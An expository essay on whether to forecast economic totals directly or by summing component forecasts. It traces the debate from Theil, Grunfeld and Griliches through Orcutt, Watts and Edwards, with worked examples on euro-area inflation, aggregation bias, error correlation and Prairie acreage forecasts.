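# Aggregate or disaggregate data in forecasting: the debate from Grunfeld and Griliches to forecast reconciliation

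## What is being compared: forecasts from totals and forecasts from components

Economists and businesses often forecast totals. National investment is the sum of what individual firms invest, and a company's sales are the sum of its sales of each product. A forecaster can predict a total from its own history, or predict the components and add up the results. The two methods usually give different answers. Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued in 1960 that aggregate data can work better. Guy Orcutt, Harold Watts and John Edwards replied later in the decade that adding up the data loses too much information. The dispute concerns sums across units such as firms, regions or products, not sums over time, such as monthly figures added into yearly ones.

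Euro area inflation is a convenient example because Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes the full calculation. Its release *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026) splits consumer prices into four groups and gives each a weight. The November figures below are early estimates reported in Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026).

| Component | Weight (%) | Annual rate, October 2026 (%) | Contribution, October (percentage points) | Annual rate, November 2026 (%) |
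|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 46.8 | 3.3 | 1.55 | 3.1 |
| Industrial goods except energy | 25.2 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| Food, alcohol and tobacco | 18.9 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| Energy | 9.0 | 21.0 | 1.89 | 18.1 |
| All items | 100 | 4.0 | 4.03 | 3.7 |

Each component's contribution is roughly its weight times its inflation rate, and the contributions add up to the total apart from rounding. Energy has 9% of the weight but accounted for nearly half of October's inflation.

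A direct forecast of this total uses a model fitted to past headline inflation and projected forward. A bottom-up forecast uses a separate model for each component, perhaps with oil prices in the energy model and wages in the services model, and combines the predictions using the weights. For people who need figures for the components, a forecaster can make a top-down forecast by predicting the total and splitting it among the components according to their shares.

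OTexts' *Single level approaches*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, describes more than one way to calculate the shares from past data. Suppose a product accounted for 10 of the 100 units a company sold in one year and 60 of the 200 it sold in the next. Averaging the yearly shares of 10% and 30% gives 20%. Dividing the product's average sales (35) by the company's (150) gives 23%. Another method is to forecast every product separately and use each one's share of the summed forecasts, which lets the shares change in future. With all these methods, the forecast of the total is still the direct forecast. That may be why some writers use "top-down" to mean a direct forecast, as *Weigh(t)ing the basket* (Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol, 2020) does in its work on euro-area inflation for the European Central Bank.

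The usual measure of accuracy for all these forecasts is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Errors of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2 percentage points give an MSE of (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.047. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. Many papers report the square root of the MSE, which is in percentage points and ranks the methods in the same order.

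### Data, level and target

Writers on "aggregate versus disaggregate" forecasting often treat three questions as one, although the answers can differ: which data to estimate on, which level to forecast at, and whether the target is the total or the components.

Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, most clearly separate the choice of data from the choice of level at which to forecast. A forecaster can predict the components from their own past values and add up the results, or predict the total from its own past. Hendry and Hubrich also propose a third method, which predicts the total directly with a single equation that includes past values of the components. Brueggemann and Luetkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, compare four forecasts because they include two versions of the bottom-up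 method. The forecaster can model the components jointly, so that past energy prices help to predict services prices, or model them one at a time. Comparing only a bottom-up forecast with one based on the total's own past changes both the data and the level, so it cannot show which change made one forecast more accurate.

The target depends on the user. A central bank with an inflation target needs the headline rate, while a retailer deciding what to stock gets little help from even an accurate forecast of total sales. Shumway and Davis (2000) observe in *Does Consistent Aggregation Really Matter?* that research on aggregation has often split between predicting a total and estimating the coefficients of an equation for it. An equation can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other. A grain trader wants a forecast of next year's wheat acreage with a small error, but a government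 considering a wheat price guarantee needs a reliable estimate of the coefficient that measures how strongly farmers respond to price.

### What a macro coefficient contains

Economists used aggregate equations for a long time before they asked what the coefficients meant. *The Problem of Aggregation of Individual Economic Relations* (van Daal and Merkies, 1985) is a history that dates the first explicit treatment of this question to a debate in *Econometrica* between 1946 and 1948. Lawrence Klein opened the debate by asking for an equation between totals that would agree exactly with the equations for individual firms. He would define the "totals" in whatever way made this possible, and in his main example they were geometric averages. S. S. Pu objected that such quantities had nothing to do with the total employment or total capital that economists cared about.

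Theil (1954), in *Linear aggregation of economic relations*, started from the usual practice of adding up the data and fitting the totals with an equation that looks like the equation for one unit. He asked what the coefficients of the equation for the totals measure, and he considered only sums and linear equations. Anim-Appiah (1972), in *Aggregate Versus Disaggregate Acreage Supply Response Models for Prairie Wheat and Barley*, works through the algebra.

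Take household spending as an example. The micro equation for household i relates its spending yᵢ to its income xᵢ:

yᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢxᵢ + eᵢ

Here bᵢ is the extra spending that follows from one more unit of income, and eᵢ is a disturbance that income does not explain. The macro equation has the same form, with total spending Y and total income X in place of the household figures. To connect the two, Theil added an "auxiliary" equation for each household, which describes how its income has moved with total income:

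xᵢ = Aᵢ + BᵢX + vᵢ

This equation has no economic theory behind it. Bᵢ is the part of a one-unit rise in total income that has typically gone to household i, and vᵢ is the household's departure from that pattern in a given period. Because the household incomes must add up to X, the Bᵢ sum to one, and the Aᵢ and the vᵢ each sum to zero. Substituting the auxiliary equations into the micro equations and adding up gives

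Y = Σ(aᵢ + bᵢAᵢ) + (ΣbᵢBᵢ)X + Σeᵢ + Σbᵢvᵢ

The macro coefficient, ΣbᵢBᵢ, is therefore a weighted average of the micro coefficients, and past movements in the distribution of income set the weights. Theil measured aggregation bias as the distance between the macro coefficient and the simple average of the bᵢ. That distance is zero if all the bᵢ are equal or all the Bᵢ are equal.

The last term, Σbᵢvᵢ, is a greater concern when forecasting the total because it is an error that the micro equations do not have. It vanishes if the bᵢ are all equal, since the vᵢ sum to zero, or if every vᵢ is zero, which happens when each component keeps a stable share of X. In either case, called perfect aggregation, the macro equation predicts the total as well as the full set of micro equations does.

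For example, suppose y has two components, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂, with no disturbances. When x₁ and x₂ are both 10, total x is 20 and total y is 10 + 30 = 40, a ratio of 2. If x₂ then rises to 20 while x₁ stays at 10, total x is 30, and the old ratio gives a forecast of 60 for total y. Actual total y is 10 + 60 = 70, so the forecast is 10 too low. The forecast misses because the whole increase went to the component with the larger coefficient, which can't be seen from total x. The forecast of 60 would have been exactly right if x₁ and x₂ had each risen to 15, or if both components had a coefficient of 2, whichever one grew.

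This works as long as the shares are stable, even if they are unequal. If x₁ always makes up a quarter of the total and x₂ three quarters, the ratio of total y to total x is always 2.5. This coefficient is biased in the sense defined above because it differs from 2, the simple average of 1 and 3. The forecasts are still perfect, so a biased macro coefficient is not by itself evidence of bad forecasts.

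After the rise in x₂, the ratio of the totals is 70 to 30, or about 2.33, although neither micro equation has changed. A forecaster who saw only the totals might conclude that behaviour had shifted. The econometrician Yrjö Vartia describes the same effect in national consumption, where the extra spending that follows a rise in total income depends on how the rise changes the distribution of income. Estimates from national data therefore have no constant value to converge to.

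With several explanatory variables, the macro coefficients become even harder to interpret, because each one can pick up effects that belong to another variable. Suppose that wheat acreage in each district depends on the wheat price and on the stocks that farmers hold. The macro coefficient on price then depends partly on how farmers respond to their stocks, so it can be low even if farmers in every district respond strongly to price. Anim-Appiah measured such distortions in equations for wheat acreage on the Canadian Prairies, using data by crop district for 1953–54 to 1968–69. Aggregation bias and the accompanying sampling error came to less than 10% of some estimated macro coefficients and about 200% of others. Although the data cover only sixteen seasons, they show that a macro coefficient can have the wrong size and even the wrong sign.

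### When component errors cancel

A bottom-up forecast has an error for every component, and the error in the total depends on how those errors combine. Suppose a forecaster overestimates energy inflation by 5 percentage points and underestimates services inflation by 1 point. With the euro-area weights, the energy error adds 0.45 points to the forecast of headline inflation and the services error subtracts 0.47. The two nearly cancel, so the headline forecast is almost exactly right even though the energy forecast was badly wrong.

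How far this happens on average depends on the correlation between the errors. If N component errors each have variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the sum = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The sum contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives the formula. If the errors average zero, this variance is also the MSE of the bottom-up forecast.

If the errors of 100 components each have a standard deviation of 1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 10 when they are uncorrelated, 33 when every pair has a correlation of 0.1, and 100 when they all move together. Modest correlations therefore matter a great deal when there are many components, and they arise easily. An unexpected rise in oil prices, for example, will make forecasts of energy, transport and food prices too low at the same time. Negative correlation reduces the error in the total.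 With two such components and a correlation of −0.5, the total is no more uncertain than either component.

Better component forecasts can therefore produce a worse forecast of the total. Suppose one method forecasts two components with uncorrelated errors that each have a variance of 1, so the error variance for the total is 2. Another method reduces each component's error variance to 0.8, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5. The error variance for the total is then 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4, so which method is better depends on whether the user needs the components or the total.

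### The presumption in favour of components

By 1960 most economists expected disaggregation to work better. Robert Solow called this belief one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices". Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, quotes the remark but defends the belief as more than a prejudice. Orcutt and Alice Rivlin had pointed out that micro data contain more information than the same data added up, since the components can't be recovered from the total alone. Zellner added that the results on aggregation bias were bound to disturb people who relied only on macro equations, even though those results covered only the linear case, where one might expect the fewest problems.

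Theil also argued, as Chalmovianský and colleagues recount, that adding up component forecasts should improve accuracy because their errors partly cancel, provided the forecaster knows the process that generates the data. The algebra above gives another reason to expect this. The summed micro equations have an error of Σeᵢ, and the macro equation has that same error plus Σbᵢvᵢ. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the macro error is the sum of their variances, so it is at least as large as the variance of the summed micro error. Anim-Appiah notes that if the explanatory variables move with the disturbances, the two parts may be negatively correlated, and the macro error can then be smaller.

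The argument also assumes that the micro equations are correct, with the right variables and the right coefficients. Grunfeld and Griliches disputed this assumption.

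## The case for aggregate data: Grunfeld and Griliches

Grunfeld and Griliches published *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* in 1960. They did not dispute Theil's algebra, but objected that it assumes the micro equations are correct, while the ones economists actually use leave things out. These omissions can harm a prediction of the total more than aggregation does.

### Two comparisons

Both of their comparisons drew on their own earlier studies. One used Grunfeld's 1958 doctoral thesis on corporate investment, whose data later became a standard teaching example in econometrics. Kleiber and Zeileis (2010), in *The Grunfeld Data at 50*, identify the eight American companies in the article as General Motors, General Electric, US Steel, Goodyear, Atlantic Refining, Union Oil, Diamond Match and American Steel Foundries. The data run from 1935 to 1954. The equation for each company was

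investment = a + b × market value + c × capital stock

Investment includes maintenance and repairs. Market value is the value of the company's shares plus the book value of its debt, and the capital stock is its accumulated plant and equipment less depreciation. Each company had its own a, b and c. The macro equation had the same form but used totals for the eight companies.

The other comparison used Griliches's 1959 study of regional demand for fertilizer. Its equations had distributed lags, which spread the effect of a change over several periods, and its variables were in logarithms. Grunfeld and Griliches aggregated the regions both by taking the logarithm of the summed regional figures and by summing the regional logarithms.

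The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that an equation explains. The macro equation has a single R² for total investment, while each of the eight company equations has its own, and none of these measures how well the equations together explain total investment. Grunfeld and Griliches therefore calculated a composite R². They added up the eight residuals (actual minus fitted investment) for each year, squared each year's sum, and added these squares over all the years. The composite R² is one minus the ratio of this figure to the sum of squared deviations of total investment from its mean. If General Motors invested 50 million dollars more than its equation implied and US Steel 40 million less, together they add only 10 million to that year's error. The macro R² has the same denominator, so the method with the higher R² has the smaller sum of squared errors.

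Anim-Appiah reports the results:

| Total | Aggregation method | Composite R² (micro equations) | R² (macro equation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, eight companies | Sums | 0.906 | 0.926 |
| Fertilizer demand | Logarithms of sums | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Fertilizer demand | Sums of logarithms | 0.987 | 0.986 |

The macro equation fitted better in two of the three cases. The fertilizer differences are tiny, and the micro equations fitted slightly better for the sums of logarithms, the only fertilizer comparison that matches the linear aggregation Theil analysed. The difference is larger for investment, where the macro equation left 7.4% of the variation unexplained and the company equations left 9.4%.

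However, Kleiber and Zeileis found a problem with the data behind that result. The totals for the eight companies in Grunfeld's thesis do not match the sum of the company figures in the same thesis. Kleiber and Zeileis could not reproduce his aggregate equation, but they closely reproduced every company equation except the one for General Motors, the largest investor in the data. They therefore suspect the General Motors figures. If the composite and macro R² refer to slightly different totals, a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence for either method.

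### Why the results contradicted Theil

The macro equation fit the investment data better than the micro equations did. This cannot happen under the assumptions of Theil's theorem, because under them aggregation can only add to the error.

The theorem assumes that each company's disturbance is unrelated to the explanatory variables of every company. Least squares, the standard way to fit such equations, only ensures that a company's residuals are uncorrelated with its own variables. General Motors might invest more than its equation predicts whenever the market values of the other seven companies are high. The sum of the residuals would then move with total market value, and the macro equation could explain part of what the company equations missed. Anim-Appiah's algebra shows that the fitted macro coefficient equals Theil's weighted average of the micro coefficients plus the slope from a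 regression of the summed micro disturbances on X. Under Theil's assumptions, that slope differs from zero only by chance. If the micro equations omit something that moves with X, the slope isn't zero even on average.

### What the micro equations leave out

Grunfeld and Griliches gave an economic reason for such a correlation. They supposed that each unit responds to the total as well as to its own circumstances:

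yᵢ = bᵢxᵢ + cᵢX + uᵢ

where X is again the sum of the xᵢ and uᵢ is a disturbance. A steel company may invest more when its own prospects improve, and more again when prospects improve for companies in general. An economist who relates yᵢ to xᵢ alone leaves X out of every micro equation. The macro equation includes X but leaves out the separate xᵢ. In a passage that Anim-Appiah quotes, Grunfeld and Griliches describe their comparison as one between "leaving one macrovariable out of K microequations" and leaving K micro variables out of the macro equation.

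Suppose two components, y₁ and y₂, each equal 0.5(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and have a variance of 1. The total is then x₁ + x₂, so the macro equation has an R² of 1. Regressing y₁ on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 0.5 and a residual of 0.5x₂. Regressing y₂ on x₂ alone gives a residual of 0.5x₁. The residuals sum to 0.5(x₁ + x₂), which has a variance of 0.5, while the total has a variance of 2. The composite R² is therefore 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

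The loss grows with the number of components. With ten components, each equal to a tenth of the sum of ten independent x's, the composite R² is 0.19 and the macro R² is still 1. The loss shrinks if the x's move together, because each component's own x then partly predicts the x's left out of its equation. With two components and a correlation of 0.5 between x₁ and x₂, the composite R² is 0.94.

Aggregation costs nothing in these examples because the components respond identically. To see the trade-off, let their responses differ:

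y₁ = (b − d)x₁ + cX
y₂ = (b + d)x₂ + cX

with x₁ and x₂ independent and of variance 1, as before. Each micro equation misses c times the other component's x, so the summed micro fits have an error variance of 2c². The macro equation misses d(x₂ − x₁), which has a variance of 2d². The macro equation therefore fits better whenever c is larger than d in absolute size. If c is 0.3 and d is 0.1, the error variances are 0.18 for the micro equations and 0.02 for the macro equation. Swapping the values of c and d reverses the result. So the case for aggregate data is strong when units respond alike and share an influence that their equations omit, and weak when units differ and respond only to their own circumstances.

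Shared influences of this kind are common in economics. In *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, Pakes (1979) gives the example of investment. A company invests according to the output it expects, which depends partly on the health of its industry, and that affects its competitors too. Another of his examples is the supply of resources such as labour. One industry can draw resources away from others by offering higher prices, but if every industry does so, the economy's fixed endowments limit the response. An equation fitted to one industry would therefore exaggerate the response of total supply.

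In a third example, which Pakes takes from Grunfeld and David Levhari, companies in a region benefit from each other's output, perhaps because they share trained workers or suppliers. Suppose a 1% increase in a company's labour raises its own output by 0.6%, and a 1% increase in the output of all companies in the region raises each company's output by a further 0.2%. The micro equation gives a labour coefficient of 0.6. The macro equation gives 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75, because it includes the spillovers. Both coefficients are correct. The micro coefficient gives the effect of one company hiring more workers, and the macro coefficient gives the effect of all of them doing so, which matters for a forecast of regional output.

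Pakes also found a large effect of this sort in data on American manufacturers. He related each company's research intensity (its research effort relative to its output) to its past growth. Within each of four industries, growth explained between 2% and 4% of the differences among companies, and its coefficient was between 2 and 6. When he compared the averages of the four industries, growth explained 99% of the differences and the coefficient was 107. A high R² means little with only four observations, but Pakes judged the gap between the coefficients far too large to be sampling error. Because companies in different industries responded to their own growth in much the same way, he looked for the explanation in influences that all companies in an industry share and that are correlated with its growth.

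He compares industries, while Grunfeld and Griliches followed totals over time, and this difference affects the micro equations. Among companies in one industry at one time, a shared influence is the same for all of them, so the constant term absorbs it and the other coefficients are unaffected. In twenty years of data on a single company, the shared influence changes from year to year, so it ends up in the residuals or distorts the coefficients of variables that move with it.

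### Why totals often have a high R²

Totals can also have a high R² because independent noise partly cancels out when companies are added together, while a common driver does not. Economists call this the grouping or synchronization effect, and it gives macro equations no advantage. Suppose each of 100 companies has an outcome equal to a common driver, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 4. For one company, the driver explains 1/(1 + 4) of the variance, so R² is 0.2. In the total, the driver contributes a variance of 100² = 10,000 and the noise contributes 100 × 4 = 400, so R² is 10,000/10,400, or 0.96.

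The micro equations predict the total as well as the macro equation does, even though each has an R² of only 0.2, compared with 0.96 for the macro equation. Each micro equation estimates one company's response to the driver, and adding up the 100 fitted values cancels the noise in the same way. If all the equations use the same explanatory variable, the least-squares macro coefficient is exactly the sum of the micro coefficients, so the two fitted totals are identical and the composite R² is also 0.96. The total's higher R² depends on the companies sharing a driver. If each company had its own independent driver with a variance of 1, the total's R² would also be 0.2.

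The composite R² removes this effect, because it measures how well the micro equations fit the total. Any remaining advantage of the macro equation, such as the 0.02 in the investment data, must have another source. In the example with two components and a composite R² of 0.75, that source is the omitted variable.

### Bad equations or bad data

Grunfeld and Griliches argued mainly that the company equations were misspecified. Even if an economist measured every company's investment, market value and capital without error, the equations would still omit X. Rob Hyndman and colleagues, in *Optimal Combination Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series* (2011), instead summarise Grunfeld and Griliches as holding that disaggregated data are error-prone, which makes the argument sound like one about measurement. Pakes credits Grunfeld and Griliches with the argument about misspecified equations, and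 Dennis Aigner and Stephen Goldfeld, writing in 1974, with an alternative explanation based on errors in the variables.

The right remedy depends on whether the problem is bad component data or bad micro equations. Measuring each component more accurately would help with bad data but would not supply a missing variable. If the micro equations omit an industry-wide or economy-wide variable, adding it to each one would help even if the component data remained as noisy as before.

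### Zellner's reply

Zellner called the article "brilliant and provocative", but he treated its results as a puzzle and thought the virtue of aggregation "questionable". He noted that Solow, who cited the article approvingly, had also asked for more evidence. Zellner thought the question mattered a great deal because the answer would influence whether economists put their effort into micro or macro research.

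The specification argument limits how far the results count against micro data, because if the fault is a missing variable, an economist can add it. In the two-component example, including X in both micro equations raises the composite R² from 0.75 to 1. More generally, if every micro equation includes the explanatory variables of all the units, the summed fits must match the total at least as closely as the macro equation does. This is because summing these regressions is equivalent to regressing the total on all the variables, each with its own coefficient, and the macro equation is a restricted version of that regression.

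In practice, there is soon too little data for this remedy. With eight companies and two variables each, every equation would have sixteen slopes and a constant, and Grunfeld had only twenty yearly observations. Such equations would fit the past closely and probably forecast badly. Adding only the totals to each company's equation would require far fewer coefficients, but the economist would still have to know which shared influences matter. Grunfeld and Griliches's logical point, that a particular set of micro equations may fail to use the extra information in micro data, therefore still holds.

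Economists who have both aggregate and disaggregate data can compare the two methods in each case. *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse, 1989) generalised Grunfeld and Griliches's criterion for choosing between them. The generalised criterion allows for contemporaneous covariances, meaning that different units' errors can be correlated in the same period.

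### From fit to forecasts

The 1960 comparisons tested how well equations fit the data, although economists often called the fitted values "predictions". R² is a weak guide to forecasts because the equation is estimated from the same outcomes it is supposed to predict. With twenty independent observations, even two irrelevant explanatory variables produce an R² of about 0.1 on average.

A trend can also produce a high R². If a total rises by 5 units a year for twenty years, the trend alone gives it a variance of about 830. An equation with a typical error of 5 units then has an R² of 0.97, even though its typical error is as large as a year's growth. A macro equation may also fit very well until the components' shares of X change.

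Most later comparisons of fit favoured micro equations. Anim-Appiah describes a 1965 study in which Ali Ismail Medani studied output from a group of firms. The composite R² was 0.93 and the macro R² was 0.91, a small but statistically significant difference. In 1967 Kanhaya Gupta fitted five wage equations to data on four British industries, and the composite R² was higher than the macro R² every time.

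Anim-Appiah's own study of the Canadian Prairies went further by testing forecasts. He fitted equations for planted acreage at three levels: 42 crop districts, three provinces and the Prairies as a whole. His basic wheat equation used the wheat price two years earlier, the stocks of wheat on farms, rainfall and a time trend. In a second version he chose the variables separately for each district, and a third included the previous year's acreage. The wheat data covered sixteen seasons and the barley data nineteen. The district and province R² values below are composites, so all the R² values refer to total Prairie acreage.

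| Equation | Districts | Provinces | Whole Prairies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, same variables everywhere | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Wheat, variables chosen by district | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Wheat, with previous acreage | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| Barley | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.784 |

The district equations fitted better than the Prairie-wide equation in every row. Anim-Appiah tested the difference in squared errors and found it significant only when he had chosen the variables by district. This is consistent with Grunfeld and Griliches's argument. When he used the same variables everywhere, many district coefficients had signs that made no economic sense, and disaggregation barely improved the fit. The gain was larger once he improved the district equations, but part of it was bound to appear because he had selected them partly for their fit.

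He re-estimated the equations on data up to 1966–67 and used them to predict the next three seasons. The table shows percentage errors in total acreage, which are negative when the forecast was too low. The district forecasts for wheat come from the version with separately chosen variables.

| Crop and season | Districts | Provinces | Whole Prairies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 1967–68 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
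| Wheat, 1968–69 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Wheat, 1969–70 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Barley, 1967–68 | −20.3 | −19.6 | −32.3 |
| Barley, 1968–69 | −11.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 |
| Barley, 1969–70 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The bottom-up forecasts from the districts were more accurate than the direct forecasts for both crops in all three seasons. They were also more accurate for wheat when every district used the same variables, though by less than half a percentage point each time. R² was a poor guide to forecast accuracy for barley. The district and Prairie-wide equations differed by less than 0.01 in R², but in 1967–68 the direct forecast was too low by nearly a third and the district forecast by a fifth.

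R² was no better at ranking the wheat forecasts. When all the equations used the same variables, the provincial equations had the highest R² but the largest error in 1969–70, at 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the district equations and 5.3% for the direct forecast.

Choosing variables by district reduced the 1969–70 wheat error from 5.1% to 3.0%. That season is the best test of the choice, because the two earlier seasons were in the data Anim-Appiah used to select the equations. In acres, the 1969–70 forecast was too high by about 730,000 with the district method and about 1.3 million with the direct method.

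Anim-Appiah nevertheless concluded that disaggregation brought no significant gain for wheat and that his results, if anything, supported Grunfeld and Griliches. He gave weight to the expense of collecting data and estimating equations for dozens of districts. His forecasts support a narrower conclusion. The district equations did better each time, but three seasons are too few to establish a general advantage. A government that needed only a rough figure for wheat might reasonably have decided that the extra accuracy was not worth the cost. For barley, the direct forecast's errors were large enough to make that decision much harder to defend.

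For barley, the provincial equations were a cheaper alternative, about as accurate as the district equations and slightly better in two of the three seasons. Gupta had also found that partial aggregation could work well. He combined his four industries into pairs in every possible way, and in nine of fifteen cases the paired equations explained total wage changes better than the four separate ones. Anim-Appiah's algebra suggests that combining units does little harm if they have similar coefficients or if their explanatory variables move closely together, and that it can still reduce the errors caused by variables missing from the separate equations.

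## The case for disaggregate data: Orcutt, Watts and Edwards

Guy Orcutt argued against relying on totals before Grunfeld and Griliches published. Orcutt (1957), in *A new type of socio-economic system*, complained that existing models of the economy predicted poorly, especially the effects of changes in government policy. He blamed much of this on the data. A national time series has few observations, each year's figure depends on the last, and the explanatory variables tend to rise and fall together. He thought such series held too little evidence to test economic hypotheses, even with better statistical methods.

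In the early 1950s Orcutt compared an economist who has only national data to a physicist who has to work out what each part of a radio does by listening to it play (Cheng 2021, *The Microeconometrics of Household Behaviour*). In a 1988 interview he said, "Time series of the aggregates had thrown away almost all the information." In Grunfeld's investment data, for example, eight companies over twenty years give 160 observations, but the macro equation used only twenty.

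### Building an economy from its units

Orcutt proposed to model the economy as a large population of people, households and firms. Each unit follows rules that set the probability of its possible actions in the next week or month, depending on its circumstances. Cheng illustrates this with a white man aged 34 years and 7 months, whose probability of dying in the next month is 0.0002. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the man dies if the number is below 0.0002. Otherwise he grows a month older and faces a new probability. The computer repeats this for everyone, month after month, and the economist then counts the simulated population as a census would. This method is now called microsimulation.

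The forecast of a total is then the sum of what the simulated units do, so the economist doesn't need a macro equation. Orcutt doubted that a reliable one would always exist. He imagined 100 people who each produce nothing from an input of 0 and one unit of output from an input of either 1 or 2. If everyone has an input of 1, total input and total output are both 100. If half have 0 and half have 2, total input is still 100 but total output is 50. Total output depends on how the input is distributed, even though everyone follows the same rule, because that rule is nonlinear.

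Orcutt and three of his doctoral students at Harvard published a working model in 1961. It followed 10,358 people in 4,580 households through births, deaths, marriages and divorces from 1950 to 1960, and took about 150 hours on an IBM 704 computer. Adding work and spending to the model would require far more household data. Orcutt became the founding director of a research institute at the University of Wisconsin in 1959, and at the university he and his colleagues set up a library of data on magnetic tape and a laboratory to run surveys. He argued that the government should spend up to $10 million a year on his approach, and predicted that the country would easily gain $1 billion in return.

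The loss of information through aggregation therefore mattered for budgets. If economists could learn nearly as much from national totals as from household data, there was little reason to pay for the surveys and the computers. Harold Watts, one of the economists who had joined Orcutt at Wisconsin, took up the question with him and John Edwards.

### How much precision aggregation costs

Orcutt, Watts and Edwards (1968), in *Data Aggregation and Information Loss*, studied the question with a simulated economy. In a simulation, the economist chooses the true coefficients and can measure how far each estimate is from them. Grunfeld and Griliches had only data from real companies, so they could compare how well their equations fitted but not how close their coefficients were to the true values. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*,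 summarise the 1968 paper as arguing that aggregation loses a substantial amount of information.

A simple case shows how large the loss can be and what it depends on. Let N companies share the same coefficient b, so that company i in year t has

yᵢₜ = bxᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Each company's x has variance s², and the x's of any two companies have correlation r. The disturbances are independent with variance σ², and the data cover T years. An economist can pool the data, which means treating all NT observations as one sample, or can add up the companies and estimate b from the T totals. With x and y measured as deviations from their means, the variances of the two estimates are approximately

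pooled data: σ²/(NTs²)

totals: σ²/(Ts²[1 + (N − 1)r])

The second formula follows because the summed disturbances have variance Nσ² and total x has variance Ns²[1 + (N − 1)r]. Comparing the formulas shows that the totals for N companies are as informative about b as separate data on 1 + (N − 1)r companies. The table gives results for 100 companies and 20 years, with s = σ = 1. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimate of b. The last two columns show how much that error adds to the MSE of a forecast of total y, compared with a forecast made with the exact value of b. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows next year's x's and that these vary as they did in the past.

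| Correlation r | Number of companies with equally informative data | Standard error, totals | Standard error, pooled data | Added forecast MSE, totals | Added forecast MSE, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.224 | 0.022 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 5% | 4.5% |

Adding up the 100 companies loses 99% of the information about b when the x's are unrelated, because one company's x rises while another's falls and the movements offset each other in the total. If the x's move almost together, the total keeps nearly all of the information.

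The loss is much smaller for forecasts. In the first row, the estimate from totals is ten times less precise, but using it raises the forecast MSE by only about 5%. Total x varies little when the companies' x's are unrelated, so the forecaster multiplies a large error in b by a small number. Most of the forecast error comes from the disturbances, which a better estimate of b would not reduce.

A precise estimate of b matters more when the future is unlike the past. If r is 0.3 and total x moves three standard deviations from its average, the error in b adds about 45% to the MSE with totals and 14% with pooled data. Precision matters most in questions about policy. A government that wants to know how much a tax change would alter investment needs the difference between two forecasts, one with the change and one without. The disturbances are the same in both and cancel, so only the error in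 b remains. Orcutt cared a great deal about such questions, so his interest in precise coefficients made sense even if they would do little to improve ordinary forecasts of totals.

Component data can also help separate the effects of different variables. Because shared movements dominate totals, two explanatory variables might have a correlation of 0.95 in national data but only 0.3 within companies. This correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − correlation²), which is about 10 at the national level and 1.1 at the company level.

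All this assumes that the economist has data on every company. Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, considered the more common case in which data are available only for some, such as those listed on a stock exchange. They judged aggregation unappealing when nearly all the micro data are available, but found that totals can give estimates that are just as precise when few are. In the example with r equal to 0.3, the total gives as precise an estimate as pooled data on 31 companies, and so a more precise one than pooled data on 20. Welsch and Kuh added that a larger total improves precision less when a few big companies dominate it, as is common in industry.

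### When components behave differently

Pooling data makes sense if companies respond alike. In *Should Aggregation Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?*, Edwards and Orcutt (1969) thought the case for disaggregated data already looked strong, but they had one "nagging concern", which was that components probably behave differently and it might then be wrong to treat their data as a single sample. They simulated components with different behaviour and concluded that disaggregated data remained important.

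In the example with 100 companies, an economist who doubts that the companies share one coefficient can fit a separate equation to each. With twenty observations per company, the individual slopes are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.22. But the average of the 100 slopes has a standard error of 0.022, the same as the pooled estimate had when all the companies shared one coefficient. When the coefficients differ, the macro equation has the extra error that Theil identified. If the true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.5 across companies and r is 0.3, the standard error from totals rises from 0.040 to 0.044.

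Differences between companies matter more for the forecast. Compared with knowing every coefficient, separate equations add about 5% to the MSE and the macro equation now adds about 23%, mostly because the companies behave differently. If the companies were identical, both would add about 5%, and only pooling would do better. Pooling forecasts better than separate equations only when the components are similar enough, so the economist needs some idea of how much they differ before choosing between the two.

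Edwards and Orcutt considered deriving their answer mathematically, but they would have had to simplify the problem to make it tractable. The algebra above has that weakness, since it assumes one explanatory variable, equal variances, independent disturbances and the same correlation between every pair of companies. Formulas soon become unmanageable if this year's output affects next year's input, or if companies respond to one another.

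In 1957, Orcutt had given a similar reason for simulating. To derive the probabilities of every possible total, an economist would have to account for every path each unit could take. Even if 100 people each make only one yes-or-no choice a month, they have 2¹²⁰⁰ possible joint histories in a year, a number with more than 360 digits. A simulation draws one history at a time, and repeated runs show the average result and how much the results vary. Orcutt also expected simulations to need fewer restrictive assumptions, and thought people with modest mathematical training would find them easier to understand.

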